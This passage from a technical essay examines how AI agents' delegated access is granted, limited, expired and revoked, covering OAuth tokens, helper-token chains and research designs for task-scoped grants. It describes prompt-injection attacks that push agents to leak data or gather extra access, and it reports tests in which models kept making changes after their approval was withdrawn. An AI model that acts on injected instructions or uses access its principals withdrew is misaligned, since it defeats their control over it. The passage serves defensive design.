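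Opened emails are still an imperfect measure of benefit. The manager's mail program might mark a summary as read when she scrolls past it, or a colleague might rely on copies that an automatic rule forwards to him. An assistant could also inflate this measure by sending notifications that she taps only to dismiss. A better measure would count actions that show interest, such as asking a question about a summary or following up a complaint in it, and would include everyone who receives the summary.

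Because the measure can be wrong, the harness should pause the grant before deleting it. It can stop the assistant from reading the inbox, tell the manager why, and keep the settings for a few weeks in case somebody misses the report. Restoring access should take one confirmation. According to the Paypers article, bank customers who reconnected late had to set up the service from scratch.

The same rule would be dangerous for the assistant that watches for supplier delays. If it sends no alerts for five months, there may have been no delays, and the manager may be glad that it is still checking. A calendar renewal is safer here, provided that the prompt shows her what the assistant has done with its access. For example, it could show that the assistant has read 6,200 emails since January and sent three alerts, two of which she acted on. If the alerts were about a supplier the company no longer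 uses, she would have good reason to let the access end.

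## Delegated tokens: expiry, renewal and revocation

The manager may renew her assistant's inbox access only twice a year, but the assistant contacts her mail provider every hour. Each time, the provider checks a token instead of asking her. Under OAuth, her single approval produces tokens that give the assistant part of her authority. These tokens can last much longer than the job she had in mind, and cancelling one doesn't always cancel the others.

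### One email, from consent to delivery

OAuth involves four parties. The manager owns the mailbox, and the harness is the client that wants to use it. An authorization server handles her consent and issues tokens, and the mail server accepts them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, uses the same arrangement. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the assistant's first email would go like this:

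1. The harness contacts the mail server without a token. The server refuses the request and replies with the scope it requires and directions to its authorization server.
2. The harness opens a browser page at the authorization server. Its request specifies the scope and the mail server, and includes a scrambled version of a secret that the harness has just generated.
3. The manager logs in and approves. Her browser passes a code back to the harness.
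4. The harness sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, which returns an access token and sometimes a refresh token. Anyone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.
5. The harness contacts the mail server again with the access token. The server checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired, covers sending email, and was meant for this server.
6. When the access token expires, the harness uses the refresh token to get a new one, and the manager sees nothing.

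She takes no part after the third step. The check in the fifth step can't distinguish an email she wanted from one the assistant is sending because of hidden instructions.

### Nested lifetimes

Her authorization, the refresh token and the access token each have their own end time. The original OAuth 2.0 standard describes refresh tokens only as "typically long-lasting". Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, proposes that neither token may outlast the authorization. If the authorization ends at *G*, then

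refresh token ends at min(*L* + *I*, *G*)

access token ends at min(*S* + *a*, *G*)

Here *L* is the last time the harness exchanged a refresh token, *I* is how long the harness may hold a refresh token without exchanging it, *S* is when the server issued the access token, and *a* is the access token's normal lifetime. The refresh token therefore has an idle limit and an absolute limit.

In Watson's example, a user approves ten days of access, and the server requires the application to exchange its refresh token for a new one at least every seven days. An exchange on day 2 produces a token that lasts until day 9. An exchange on day 7 produces one that lasts only three more days, because the authorization ends on day 10. If the application waits until day 8 to make its first exchange, its first refresh token will have expired, and the user has to approve access again.

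An authorization can also have different end times for different scopes. If one refresh token covers a year of calendar access and a week of email, Watson recommends that the server report the earlier end time. The harness may then ask the manager to renew both when only the email access is about to end. Separate tokens avoid this, but she may have to approve each one.

Many systems have no such outer limit. Companies that use Entra, Microsoft's login service, can set access tokens to last between ten minutes and a day, according to Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*, but they can't set the lifetime of refresh tokens in the same way. Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* gives a default of 90 days for most applications. Each exchange produces a new refresh token, so an assistant that runs every day may never reach the limit.

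A ten-minute access token does little to limit a thief who also has the refresh token. The thief can get a new access token every ten minutes for 90 days, and can keep going with the newer refresh tokens. The harness often stores both tokens together, so an intruder who finds one will probably find the other.

Short-lived access tokens help more when only the access token leaks. The harness sends it to the mail server with every request, so it may end up in the server's logs, whereas the refresh token goes only to the authorization server. Exchanging the refresh token for new access tokens frequently also gives the authorization server regular chances to refuse the exchange.

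Rotation can reveal a stolen refresh token. The authorization server retires each refresh token when it issues the next one, so if both the harness and a thief try to use the same token, the second attempt shows that someone has copied it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires rotation for clients that can't store a secret securely, such as many desktop apps. Microsoft also replaces refresh tokens but doesn't revoke the old ones, so a copied token can still work after the harness gets a new one.

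Signing out may not help either. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* explains that ending a Google browser session doesn't affect an application's refresh token. Changing a password ends only some tokens. Google's documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, states that a password change can end a token that includes Gmail access. At Microsoft, the effect depends on the type of application. Applications that run on a server and have their own secret, as many hosted assistants do, keep their tokens if the manager changes her own password. They also keep them if an administrator resets it in the Azure portal, but lose them if the reset is done in the Entra admin center. She would be wise to disconnect the assistant explicitly.

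### Ways to narrow a token

| Mechanism | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | A tool passing its caller's token on to another service | A new token that outlasts the old one |
| Key-bound token | Use of a copied token without its key | Misuse by the agent, or by an intruder who can use the key |
| Request for one action on one resource | A broad approval for a narrow job | Whether the user may delegate the action, and whether the service enforces the limit |
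| Temporary cloud credential | Long-term use of a leaked credential | An agent that can always get another one |

Suppose the assistant corrects delivery dates through an orders tool that has to contact the production database. If the tool forwarded the assistant's token, the database would be accepting a token meant for a different service. With token exchange, the tool instead sends the token to the authorization server and gets a new one for the database. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) notes that the new token can include information about the client, the tool's server and the resource.

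*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the standard for delegated tokens, and it distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If an assistant uses a database by impersonating a manager, the database can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the token identifies the manager as the person whose authority is in use and the assistant as the current actor. If the assistant hands the work to a helper, the helper becomes the current actor and the assistant moves into a nested record of earlier actors. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts only a minute.

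That nested record is less dependable than it looks, because the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain across several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and defines six ways to fill it, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format for recording who acts for whom across several kinds of token.

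Key binding makes a stolen token harder to use. Under RFC 9449, the harness creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The harness uses the private key to sign a short proof for each request, much as Project Athena required fresh proof with each Kerberos ticket. If Drift's tokens had been key-bound, the thieves who took them would have needed the private keys to use them. But if hidden instructions mislead the assistant, the harness signs the harmful request with the correct key. Surapani and colleagues point out that proving possession of a key doesn't prove that the task was authorized.

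A standard called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application request permission for one action on one resource. Biometric Update illustrates it with Emily's request to view a single dashboard. The manager's harness could request permission to change the delivery dates of forty listed orders instead of requesting "database write". Her company would still have to decide whether she may delegate that change, and the database would have to enforce the limit. The request format doesn't determine which orders "fix the late orders" should cover.

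Cloud providers offer temporary credentials that carry only some of a broader role's permissions. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials lasting 15 to 60 minutes, each with a session policy that limits it to the permissions one task needs. If a database correction takes four minutes, a 15-minute credential issued at the start stays valid for 11 minutes after the work is done. AWS also lets a company restrict access to a time window, so if the correction starts at 11:00, a rule that ends access at 11:05 could cut those 11 minutes to one.

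These limits work only if something controls when the agent can get a new credential. An agent that can ask for the database role at any hour has standing access, even if every credential expires after 15 minutes.

### Rules and drafts for agents

The MCP specification, last revised on 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional. Under its rules, a server that connects over the web and supports authorization should use OAuth. A tool running as a local program should instead take its credentials from its environment on the user's computer, and these could include an API key with no expiry date.

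For web connections, the harness must specify which server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for other servers. A tool server can't forward the harness's token to another service, so it needs a separate token for that service. If the manager cancels the assistant's token for a mail tool, the tool may therefore still hold its own token for her mailbox.

Under the rules, access tokens should be short-lived, but there is no set number of minutes. The authorization server decides whether to issue a refresh token. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that refresh tokens matter more for agents because agents can keep working long after the user's last interaction. The July revision describes how clients can request refresh tokens.

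An agent's scope can also grow as it works. If an assistant has permission to read orders and then tries to change one, the server refuses and specifies the extra scope required. The harness should then request the new scope along with those it requested before, so that it keeps the access it still needs. But MCP describes no step for giving up the extra scope. If the manager approves write access at 11:00, the assistant may still have it in the afternoon, when it only needs to read. A harness could avoid this by requesting a separate, short-lived token for the write and discarding it afterwards.

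InfoQ (2026) reports that repeated authorization prompts are a major problem for businesses using MCP. An MCP extension moves the authorization decision to the company's identity provider, the system that employees log in to. Employees log in once and get access to the servers the company has approved. This spares them many prompts, but an employee may never have decided that her assistant should have a particular kind of access.

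Other proposals are designed for agents from the start instead of adapting OAuth. In AAuth, an agent signs every request with its own key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. *AAuth-Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) describes a "person server" that represents the user and decides which tools the agent may call. For a longer job, the agent can propose a "mission" in ordinary language, and the person server evaluates each request against it. AAuth is still a draft, and Hardt published another revision in September 2026.

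### Short expiry or fast revocation

Many access tokens contain everything a service needs to check them. The service verifies the authorization server's signature and reads the scope and expiry without contacting any other system. This is fast and still works if the authorization server is down. But if someone revokes the access, the service keeps accepting the token until it expires.

With a live check, the service verifies each token with the authorization server when it arrives, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), on the security firm ERNW's blog Insinuator, reports that Microsoft rejected this approach because an extra query for every request would take too many resources at its scale. The extra queries matter less for a retailer's production database, where the manager's assistant makes one correction a day.

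A third method is for the authorization server to notify services when something changes, as Microsoft does with continuous access evaluation. If an administrator revokes a user's access, Entra sends an event to the service, which rejects the user's tokens even if they haven't expired. The application has to return to Entra, which can require a new login.

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* explains that the company first tried shorter tokens but found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk. Event signals let it lengthen tokens instead. An access token usually lasts about an hour, but one covered by continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft says the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security.

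The table shows how long a thief can use an access token copied just after Entra issues it, if the thief gets no refresh token and an event signal takes five minutes to arrive.

| When an administrator revokes access | 90-minute token, no signal | 28-hour token, with signal | 90-minute token, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes after the theft | 90 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 3 hours after the theft | 90 minutes | 3 hours 5 minutes | 90 minutes |
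| Never | 90 minutes | 28 hours | 90 minutes |

The long token is safer than a 90-minute token with no signal only if someone notices the theft quickly. At Cloudflare, the thief had access for more than a week before Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens. A short token with event signals is at least as safe in every row, but it brings back the frequent renewals that Microsoft wanted to avoid.

### How well the signals work

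Microsoft aims for nearly immediate revocation but warns that events can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Insinuator tested four services by triggering each kind of event three times and checking every ten seconds whether the token still worked.

| Service or rule | Usual time until the token stopped working |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams | 10–40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes |
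| Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes |
| Network location rules, all four services | Immediate |

Three measurements are too few for precise averages, but they suggest the delay is usually minutes at most. Exchange Online, which handles email, was the slowest, and a misled assistant could send a lot of messages in five minutes.

A bigger weakness is that few resources support continuous access evaluation. Insinuator obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft resources, and only 33 (4.5%) supported it. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, showed no sign of support. Only 7 of the 33 issued the longer tokens, so most resources lack the faster revocation but also avoid the longer exposure.

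The application also has to ask for a token that event signals can cancel, and some of Microsoft's own applications didn't always do so. A thief with an ordinary refresh token can ask for an access token without this protection. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) recommends device-bound tokens as a complement, which are meant to stop a thief from using a stolen refresh token to get new access tokens. Companies can also limit the longer tokens to the usual 60–90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

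Most of the events concern people, such as a disabled account, a changed password or an administrator's decision to revoke access. Removing someone from a group isn't one of them, and Microsoft says such a change can take up to a day to take effect. No event covers an agent that has finished its job or started behaving strangely, so the harness would have to detect this and request revocation itself.

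Microsoft has begun to address software identities too. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August 2026 post about immediately revoking tokens held by service principals, the identities that applications use in Entra. This matters for agents that don't use a person's account.

### The agent's own identity

An agent can use the manager's identity, or it can have its own identity and act on her behalf. The choice affects who can end its access and what happens when she leaves the company.

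| Question | The assistant uses her identity | The assistant has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the database's log? | The manager | The assistant, and the manager if the token records both |
| How can the company stop only the assistant? | Find and cancel its tokens | Disable its identity |
| What happens if the company closes her account? | The assistant should lose access too | The assistant may keep its access |
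| What can go wrong with its permissions? | It may get everything she can do | It may do things for her that she isn't allowed to do |

Using the user's identity is simpler for a personal assistant, especially for reading a calendar. A separate identity is better for shared systems because the company can investigate or stop the assistant without locking the user out, but somebody has to own that identity and remove it when nobody needs it. An MCP extension lets background services log in as themselves, without a user's consent, and these services are particularly easy to forget.

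In 2026 advice on securing agents, Microsoft tells companies to make it clear which identity an agent is using. Otherwise, after an incident, the logs may show which tool the agent called but not who authorized it. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a permanent identity with a named owner and minimal permissions. Time limits should generally apply to entitlements, such as an activated role, a token or an approval, rather than to the identity. When the agent needs more access for a job, it gets a temporary entitlement and returns to its minimal permissions afterwards.

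A permanent identity lets investigators follow one agent's actions over months. If the company created a new identity for each correction, it would have hundreds to track and remove. The risk is that the agent's minimal permissions grow. In a typical case described by Microsoft, a team gives an agent a broad read-only role, later finds that the agent needs to fix something, grants more write access than the job requires, and never narrows it.

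AWS divides the limits between several identities. The agent's role sets the most it can do, the temporary credential narrows this for a single task, and the user's token adds the user's own limits. For the manager's correction, the role could allow changes only to delivery dates, the credential could cover the late orders for 15 minutes, and the database could confirm from the manager's token that she may change them. If one of these limits is too broad, the others still apply.

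AWS and Microsoft both recommend regular reviews, and AWS suggests checking for unused permissions every quarter. Microsoft also advises practising revocation by disabling an agent's identity and replacing its credentials. A practice run could show that the manager's assistant has stopped while a helper it started is still changing orders.

### A helper whose token outlives its parent's

Suppose the manager approves 15 minutes of database access at 11:00. The assistant divides the work among helpers, and the authorization server gives every exchanged token a default lifetime of one hour.

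| Time | What happens | When the new token ends |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The assistant gets a token | 11:15 |
| 11:10 | It exchanges its token for one for a helper | 12:10 |
| 12:05 | The helper exchanges its token for one for a second helper | 13:05 |

She approved access until 11:15, but an agent she may not know about can use the database until 13:05. Each further exchange could add almost another hour.

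Under RFC 8693, the old token's expiry may influence the new one's, but the new token can outlast the old one. Revocation doesn't automatically pass down the chain, so if the manager cancels the assistant's token at 11:12, the first helper's token can keep working for another 58 minutes.

The record of earlier actors identifies the assistant but doesn't include when the assistant's token expired. Under the standard, services must also ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The database could therefore accept the helper's token even if it had a record that the assistant had lost access.

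The authorization server can apply the five-plane architecture's rule that a helper gets no more time than its parent has left. The first helper's token would then end at 11:15, and the second helper couldn't get one at 12:05. If the first helper needed ten minutes, the assistant would have to ask the manager for more time before starting it. Extending the assistant's token later wouldn't normally extend the helper's, so the helper would need another token exchange. This is useful because the authorization server can check again whether the helper should continue.

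Even with this rule, a helper could keep changing orders for three minutes after the manager revoked access at 11:12. It would stop sooner if every token in the chain carried the identifier of the manager's original grant and the database checked before each write that the grant was still active. Revoking the grant would then stop the assistant and all its helpers at their next write.

McGuinness argues in *Mission Architecture on AAuth* for a similar record of authority that lasts across several tokens and helpers, and notes in *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* that AAuth tokens can carry information about their mission. The database would still have to check whether the mission was active. Otherwise, a helper with a locally checked token could finish the whole batch before its token expired, even if the mission had ended.

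## Grants that end with the task

A task-scoped grant covers one task and ends when the task does. For the manager's database correction, this means the assistant has no access beyond the time it needs. A fixed time limit can't do this reliably, because somebody has to guess beforehand how long the work will take.

But something has to determine when the task is over. The assistant can't reliably judge this, and the manager may be in a meeting when the correction finishes at 11:04. The harness can use an event it observes itself, such as the database confirming that the last late order has its new date, if someone has specified that event in advance.

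The start of a task is easier to identify, since it usually begins with an instruction or a scheduled time. Changes partway through are harder to handle. If the manager adds "and tell the customers" at 11:03, the assistant now needs permission to send email. A grant that grew with each new instruction would soon cover her whole day. If the harness treats the emails as a new task, the database access can end before the assistant sends the first email.

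### A temporary extension in PORTICO

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that gives coding agents extra access for part of a task. A contract written before the work starts lists the agent's initial access, the extensions it may request, the things it may never do, and the events that end each extension. PORTICO checks every tool call against this contract.

In the main example, an agent has to make a program pass an optional timeout setting from one file, `src/api.py`, to another, `src/serialization.py`.

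1. The agent starts with access to the API file, its test file and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids them.
3. It requests the serialization file. The contract allows this extension, so PORTICO issues temporary handles, which are references that work only for particular files and actions while the grant lasts.
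4. The agent reads and edits the file.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handles. The agent keeps its initial access.
6. If the agent tries to use an old handle, PORTICO refuses.

The agent still remembers the file's name and contents after the fifth step, but it can't open the file again without a new grant. That grant requires a new event that PORTICO treats as trusted, such as a person's approval or the start of another phase of work.

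A test result can end a grant because PORTICO runs the test itself and ignores any claim by the agent that it has finished. The test is an imperfect signal because the contract also lets the agent edit the test file, so a misled agent could hold on to the extension by keeping the test failing. The contract has other endings, including the end of the phase, but an absolute limit would be a simple extra safeguard.

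### PORTICO's results

To measure the effect of ending grants, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of PORTICO that issued the same extensions at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both versions completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent later tried to reread a file from a finished part of the task, PORTICO blocked it all ten times, while the second version always allowed it.

In six further cases, a model was instructed to reuse access that had ended to write files, alter version-control data or contact an outside server. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version allowed them all. Because the misuse was part of the set-up, these tests confirm that the mechanism works but don't show how often agents misuse old access in ordinary work.

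The extensions were essential. On coding tasks that often needed additional files, PORTICO completed 21% of runs when the agent had only its initial access, and 161 of 185 runs (87%) with extensions. With a fixed list of allowed tools, the agent completed 180 runs, but more access stayed open throughout.

Ending access too early can also keep agents from finishing their tasks. Across 42 combinations of model and contract on real software projects, agents completed 31 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when extensions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a grant while the agent still needed it or gave the agent no way to regain access, and some agents never asked again.

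Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts took to write. For a four-minute database correction, writing one could easily take longer than the job.

### Task templates with a fixed ceiling

The Agent Access Model, the design by Silverlock that includes the Trust Ratchet, spreads this effort over many runs. Someone writes a template once for each kind of job. When a run starts, the system works out the most that the agent may do:

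ceiling = template ∩ user's authority ∩ agent service's authority ∩ data owner's policy

If the template allows changes to all orders but the manager may change only those from her own region, the assistant can change only her region's orders. Its credential expires no later than the end of the task. The harness can renew the credential while the work continues, but renewal can't widen the assistant's access or extend the task's maximum length. If the same job runs again tomorrow, it is a new task with a new credential.

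Silverlock's finance agent has a permission ceiling that lasts ten minutes. Under it, the agent may fetch a settlement report from a payment company, contact that company's support desk, compare the report with two ledgers and post a summary. The report is protected data, so the agent loses its outside routes, including the support desk, before it receives the report. If any enforcing component fails to confirm the change, the report stays blocked.

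The agent then reads a ledger entry with hidden instructions to send the full account history to the support desk. The ten minutes aren't over and the original template allowed support requests, so neither a time limit nor a fixed scope would have stopped this. The attack fails because the agent lost the ability to send support requests when it received the report. The summary can't leak the ledgers either, since it has room only for a status and some totals.

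PORTICO can add access during a task if the contract provides for it. The Agent Access Model never does, so if the finance agent discovers that it needs a third ledger, someone has to authorise a new task in a fresh environment. This stops an agent from gaining more access by persuasion, but the work done so far may be lost. Silverlock presents a design and reports no tests of how often this would happen.

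### Tests of task-based scoping

Templates help only with tasks that somebody foresaw. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tests whether software can work out the right permissions for a new task from its description. After training on 500 tasks at a fictional company, a small language model predicted which of 15 permissions were needed for each of 100 other tasks.

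Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the excess exposure of an agent that always held all 15 permissions. Adding the task predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%. Both figures give riskier permissions more weight.

That figure also counts permissions the system should have left in place. In the combined system, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, the author had set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and average precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning about nine in ten granted permissions were necessary. No setting met both requirements. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, 11% of tasks lacked a needed permission at the main setting, but 42% of tasks received more permissions than they needed.

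Part of the problem was that the listed permissions were too broad. "Read the database" covered both harmless and confidential records, so an assistant could get too much access even when the prediction was perfect.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested what happens when the scope is right. Five models worked on 128 invented tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, and the material they read for every task contained hidden instructions. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next request, then submitted that same request with a broad credential and with three task-scoped ones, so differences between the credentials couldn't result from the model choosing differently the second time.

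With the broad credential, 8.9% to 37.8% of the requests caused harm, depending on the model. With the scoped credentials, none did, and the service blocked no request that the task allowed. The models were small, and today's leading models are much harder to mislead, but the scoped result should hold for stronger models too because it depends on the service refusing the request.

Researchers had written the correct scope for each task by hand, a step that the permission-prediction study found to be difficult. Hagverdiyev also didn't check whether the models' final answers were right. After a refusal, the models chose a safe next step in 54% to 100% of cases, but a safe step can still leave the task unfinished.

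### When the plan needs more access

*Elastic least privilege*, the proposal in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, is meant for agents whose needs change as they work. The agent always holds a small baseline of access, and its owner sets an outer boundary. Between the two, the agent can take out leases. If *w* is the power of the access, the longest lease is

60/*w* minutes

With the suggested weights of 1 for reading and 3 for writing, the agent can hold read access for 60 minutes and write access for 20. A budget limits how much it can hold in total. Each minute, the system deducts

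*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

with one term for each lease. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as all three abilities in Meta's Rule of Two, and each *h* rises with repeated requests. If the budget runs out, the system withdraws every lease.

Unlike most permission systems, this one shows the agent the prices while it is planning. In a simulated example, an agent has to repair a program that no longer builds. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute, while reading and writing together cost about 12. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, adds write access for six minutes, then returns both leases, for a total of 93 units. Taking both leases for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

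PORTICO ignores an agent's statement that it has finished, but here the agent may give up access at any time. This is safe because a false claim to have finished can only reduce what the agent can do.

In a second simulation, hidden instructions make an agent request one private code repository after another. The rate at which access uses up the budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the budget can't cover the ninth repository. The owner then gets one combined request for 22 private repositories from an agent that was supposed to be summarising public comments, which should look far stranger than 22 separate prompts. By then the agent has already read from eight repositories, so the budget alone wouldn't have prevented a leak. The rule against forbidden combinations prevents it by blocking the agent from publishing anything.

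These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would try to save their budget. A misled agent could also waste its budget on purpose to block legitimate work.

### Withdrawal between the check and the change

Even a grant that ends at the right moment can have the "time of check to time of use" flaw. If the manager withdraws her approval just after the harness checks it, the assistant's write can still go through.

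*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which moves the final check to the moment a change takes effect. The check and the change form a single step, so nothing can come between them. The change must meet five conditions.

| Condition | What must be true | How the manager's correction could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An approval for this change is still in force | She withdrew it a second ago |
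| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | A colleague has edited the spreadsheet of new dates |
| Completed dependencies | Earlier steps that the change relies on have finished | The delivery company hasn't confirmed the dates |
| Exact binding | The change is the one she approved | The write would alter a different order |
| Eligible path | This agent or branch of the work may still act | She has cancelled the helper that is sending the write |

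The same approval has to satisfy all five conditions. If different approvals could satisfy different conditions, the system could make a change that nobody currently approves. Suppose the manager approves a correction based on version 7 of the spreadsheet, then approves another based on version 8 and withdraws that second approval. A system that checked separately for a live approval and a current version would find the first approval and version 8. It would then write the version 8 dates, which she no longer approves.

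Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws that vendors have since fixed. Thirteen concerned OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code, so they are weak evidence of how common such flaws are across products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. For instance, a prompt displayed a command but left out some of its arguments, and an approval to run something on one machine also worked on another. A shorter grant would not have fixed any of these mismatches.

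In the other five, something changed after the approval. One product ran a script whose contents had changed since the user approved it. Another approval remained in effect after the company tightened its policy. Shorter grants would have left less time for such changes, but a script can change within seconds.

### How agents responded to a withdrawal

An agent that learned of a withdrawal might stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the facts behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those facts changed. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often agents using a service that didn't enforce the rule completed the task by making a change they were no longer authorized to make.

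| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the tasks. The first column is partly unfair to the models, since in 22 of the 36 cases nothing they could read would have revealed the change.

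Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12. Harnesses should therefore send notices rather than wait for agents to ask. But a notice can't help if it arrives after the agent has sent its write request, which is how 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with notices happened.

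LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, leaves this gap. It can pause for a person's approval and then run the approved action without checking whether anything has changed. In one set of tests, it carried out all 28 writes that had lost their authorization during the pause. With a check when each write was committed, the system refused all 28.

An AI assistant can continue a task after being refused access. In a coding test, three of the models were not told that they had lost permission to publish to a live system. After the service rejected their attempts, they published to a separately approved test system in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions suggested.

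CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's software for selecting a valid justification, took an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than simpler code that enforced the same policy. The complete process, including communication between the approval service and the database, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Both delays are far shorter than the time a model takes to choose its next action.

If approvals and orders are on separate systems, the database can't check the approval and make the change in one step. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation that works once, for one exact change. The manager can't stop the change by withdrawing approval after that, so the reservation should expire quickly. In cloud tests with many simultaneous writes to separate records, more than 99% of the writes finished within 300 milliseconds.

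The manager's approval should depend only on the spreadsheet and the orders she wants to correct. If it depended on the whole order database staying the same, any new purchase would invalidate it.

### Open-ended work and repeated approvals

Some work has no natural end. The assistant reads the manager's calendar whenever she needs to find a free time, and the inbox watcher must look for delays all year. Her harness could treat each search for a meeting time as a separate task, but that would add complexity to restrict access that can do little harm. Calendar access should instead end each day, and inbox access should be renewed periodically. Long projects are easier to divide. PORTICO ends an extension when one part of the job is done, so nobody has to decide when the whole project is complete.

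A new grant for every task need not mean a new approval prompt for every task. For routine jobs, a person can approve a template, and each run stays within it. For other jobs, the user's instruction can serve as the approval. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each online service work out from the instruction which requests it should receive.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. If Citi reports a balance of $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi, but asks her before accepting $101, or $100 to anyone else. Citi signs the balance so the agent can't alter it. No permission remains after the payment. In tests, the system accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 altered requests. For the 44 ordinary tasks that needed at least three calls, one instruction replaced several prompts.

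Sharma and colleagues assume that the instruction is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully before submitting it. "Change order 42 to Friday" is unambiguous, but "fix the late orders" doesn't specify which orders, so each service would have to infer them. The assistant could list the orders and ask the user to confirm them once. That is still a prompt, and she might approve it without reading it, but she would see the whole job instead of a series of separate calls.

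Templates can also become too broad, since their writers have an incentive to include extra access to avoid complaints. Silverlock suggests reviewing templates against records of what agents actually did. If twenty runs of an order template changed only delivery dates, the review could propose removing access to prices and addresses. If a necessary step kept failing, it could propose adding access. A person decides whether to make the change, which affects only later runs. Neither pattern is conclusive, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

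### Agents that stay after the task

Ending a grant doesn't necessarily remove the agent. It may leave behind a scheduled job, a connection to another service or a background process that can ask for access again. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, argue that users should be able to choose among three limits:

- The agent leaves when the task is complete, and the system removes its access, connections and scheduled jobs.
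- The agent may stay but may not start anything unless the user asks.
- The agent may stay and act on its own but may not expand into new applications, roles or kinds of access.

The manager could choose the first for the database and the second for her calendar. The third suits the inbox watcher, which has to act without being asked but has no reason to read her files.

These choices come from privacy law, earlier research and a review of existing products. Kochar and colleagues didn't survey users, so their work doesn't show how many people would choose each one. They found that only 11 of the 28 AI products where the first choice would make sense documented a way to revoke an agent's access and clear its working state, while 21 of 28 let users limit which applications, sites or files an agent could reach. The review relied on companies' documentation, so it doesn't show whether the controls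 work.

The researchers also built eight prototypes of their proposals. In one, an update adds an email tool and a behaviour tracker to a productivity assistant six months after the user signed up, and both stay off until the user approves them. None of the prototypes shows an agent being removed after its task. To remove the assistant after the manager's correction, the harness would need a record of everything the assistant set up between 11:00 and 11:04, including any job scheduled to run the correction again the next day.
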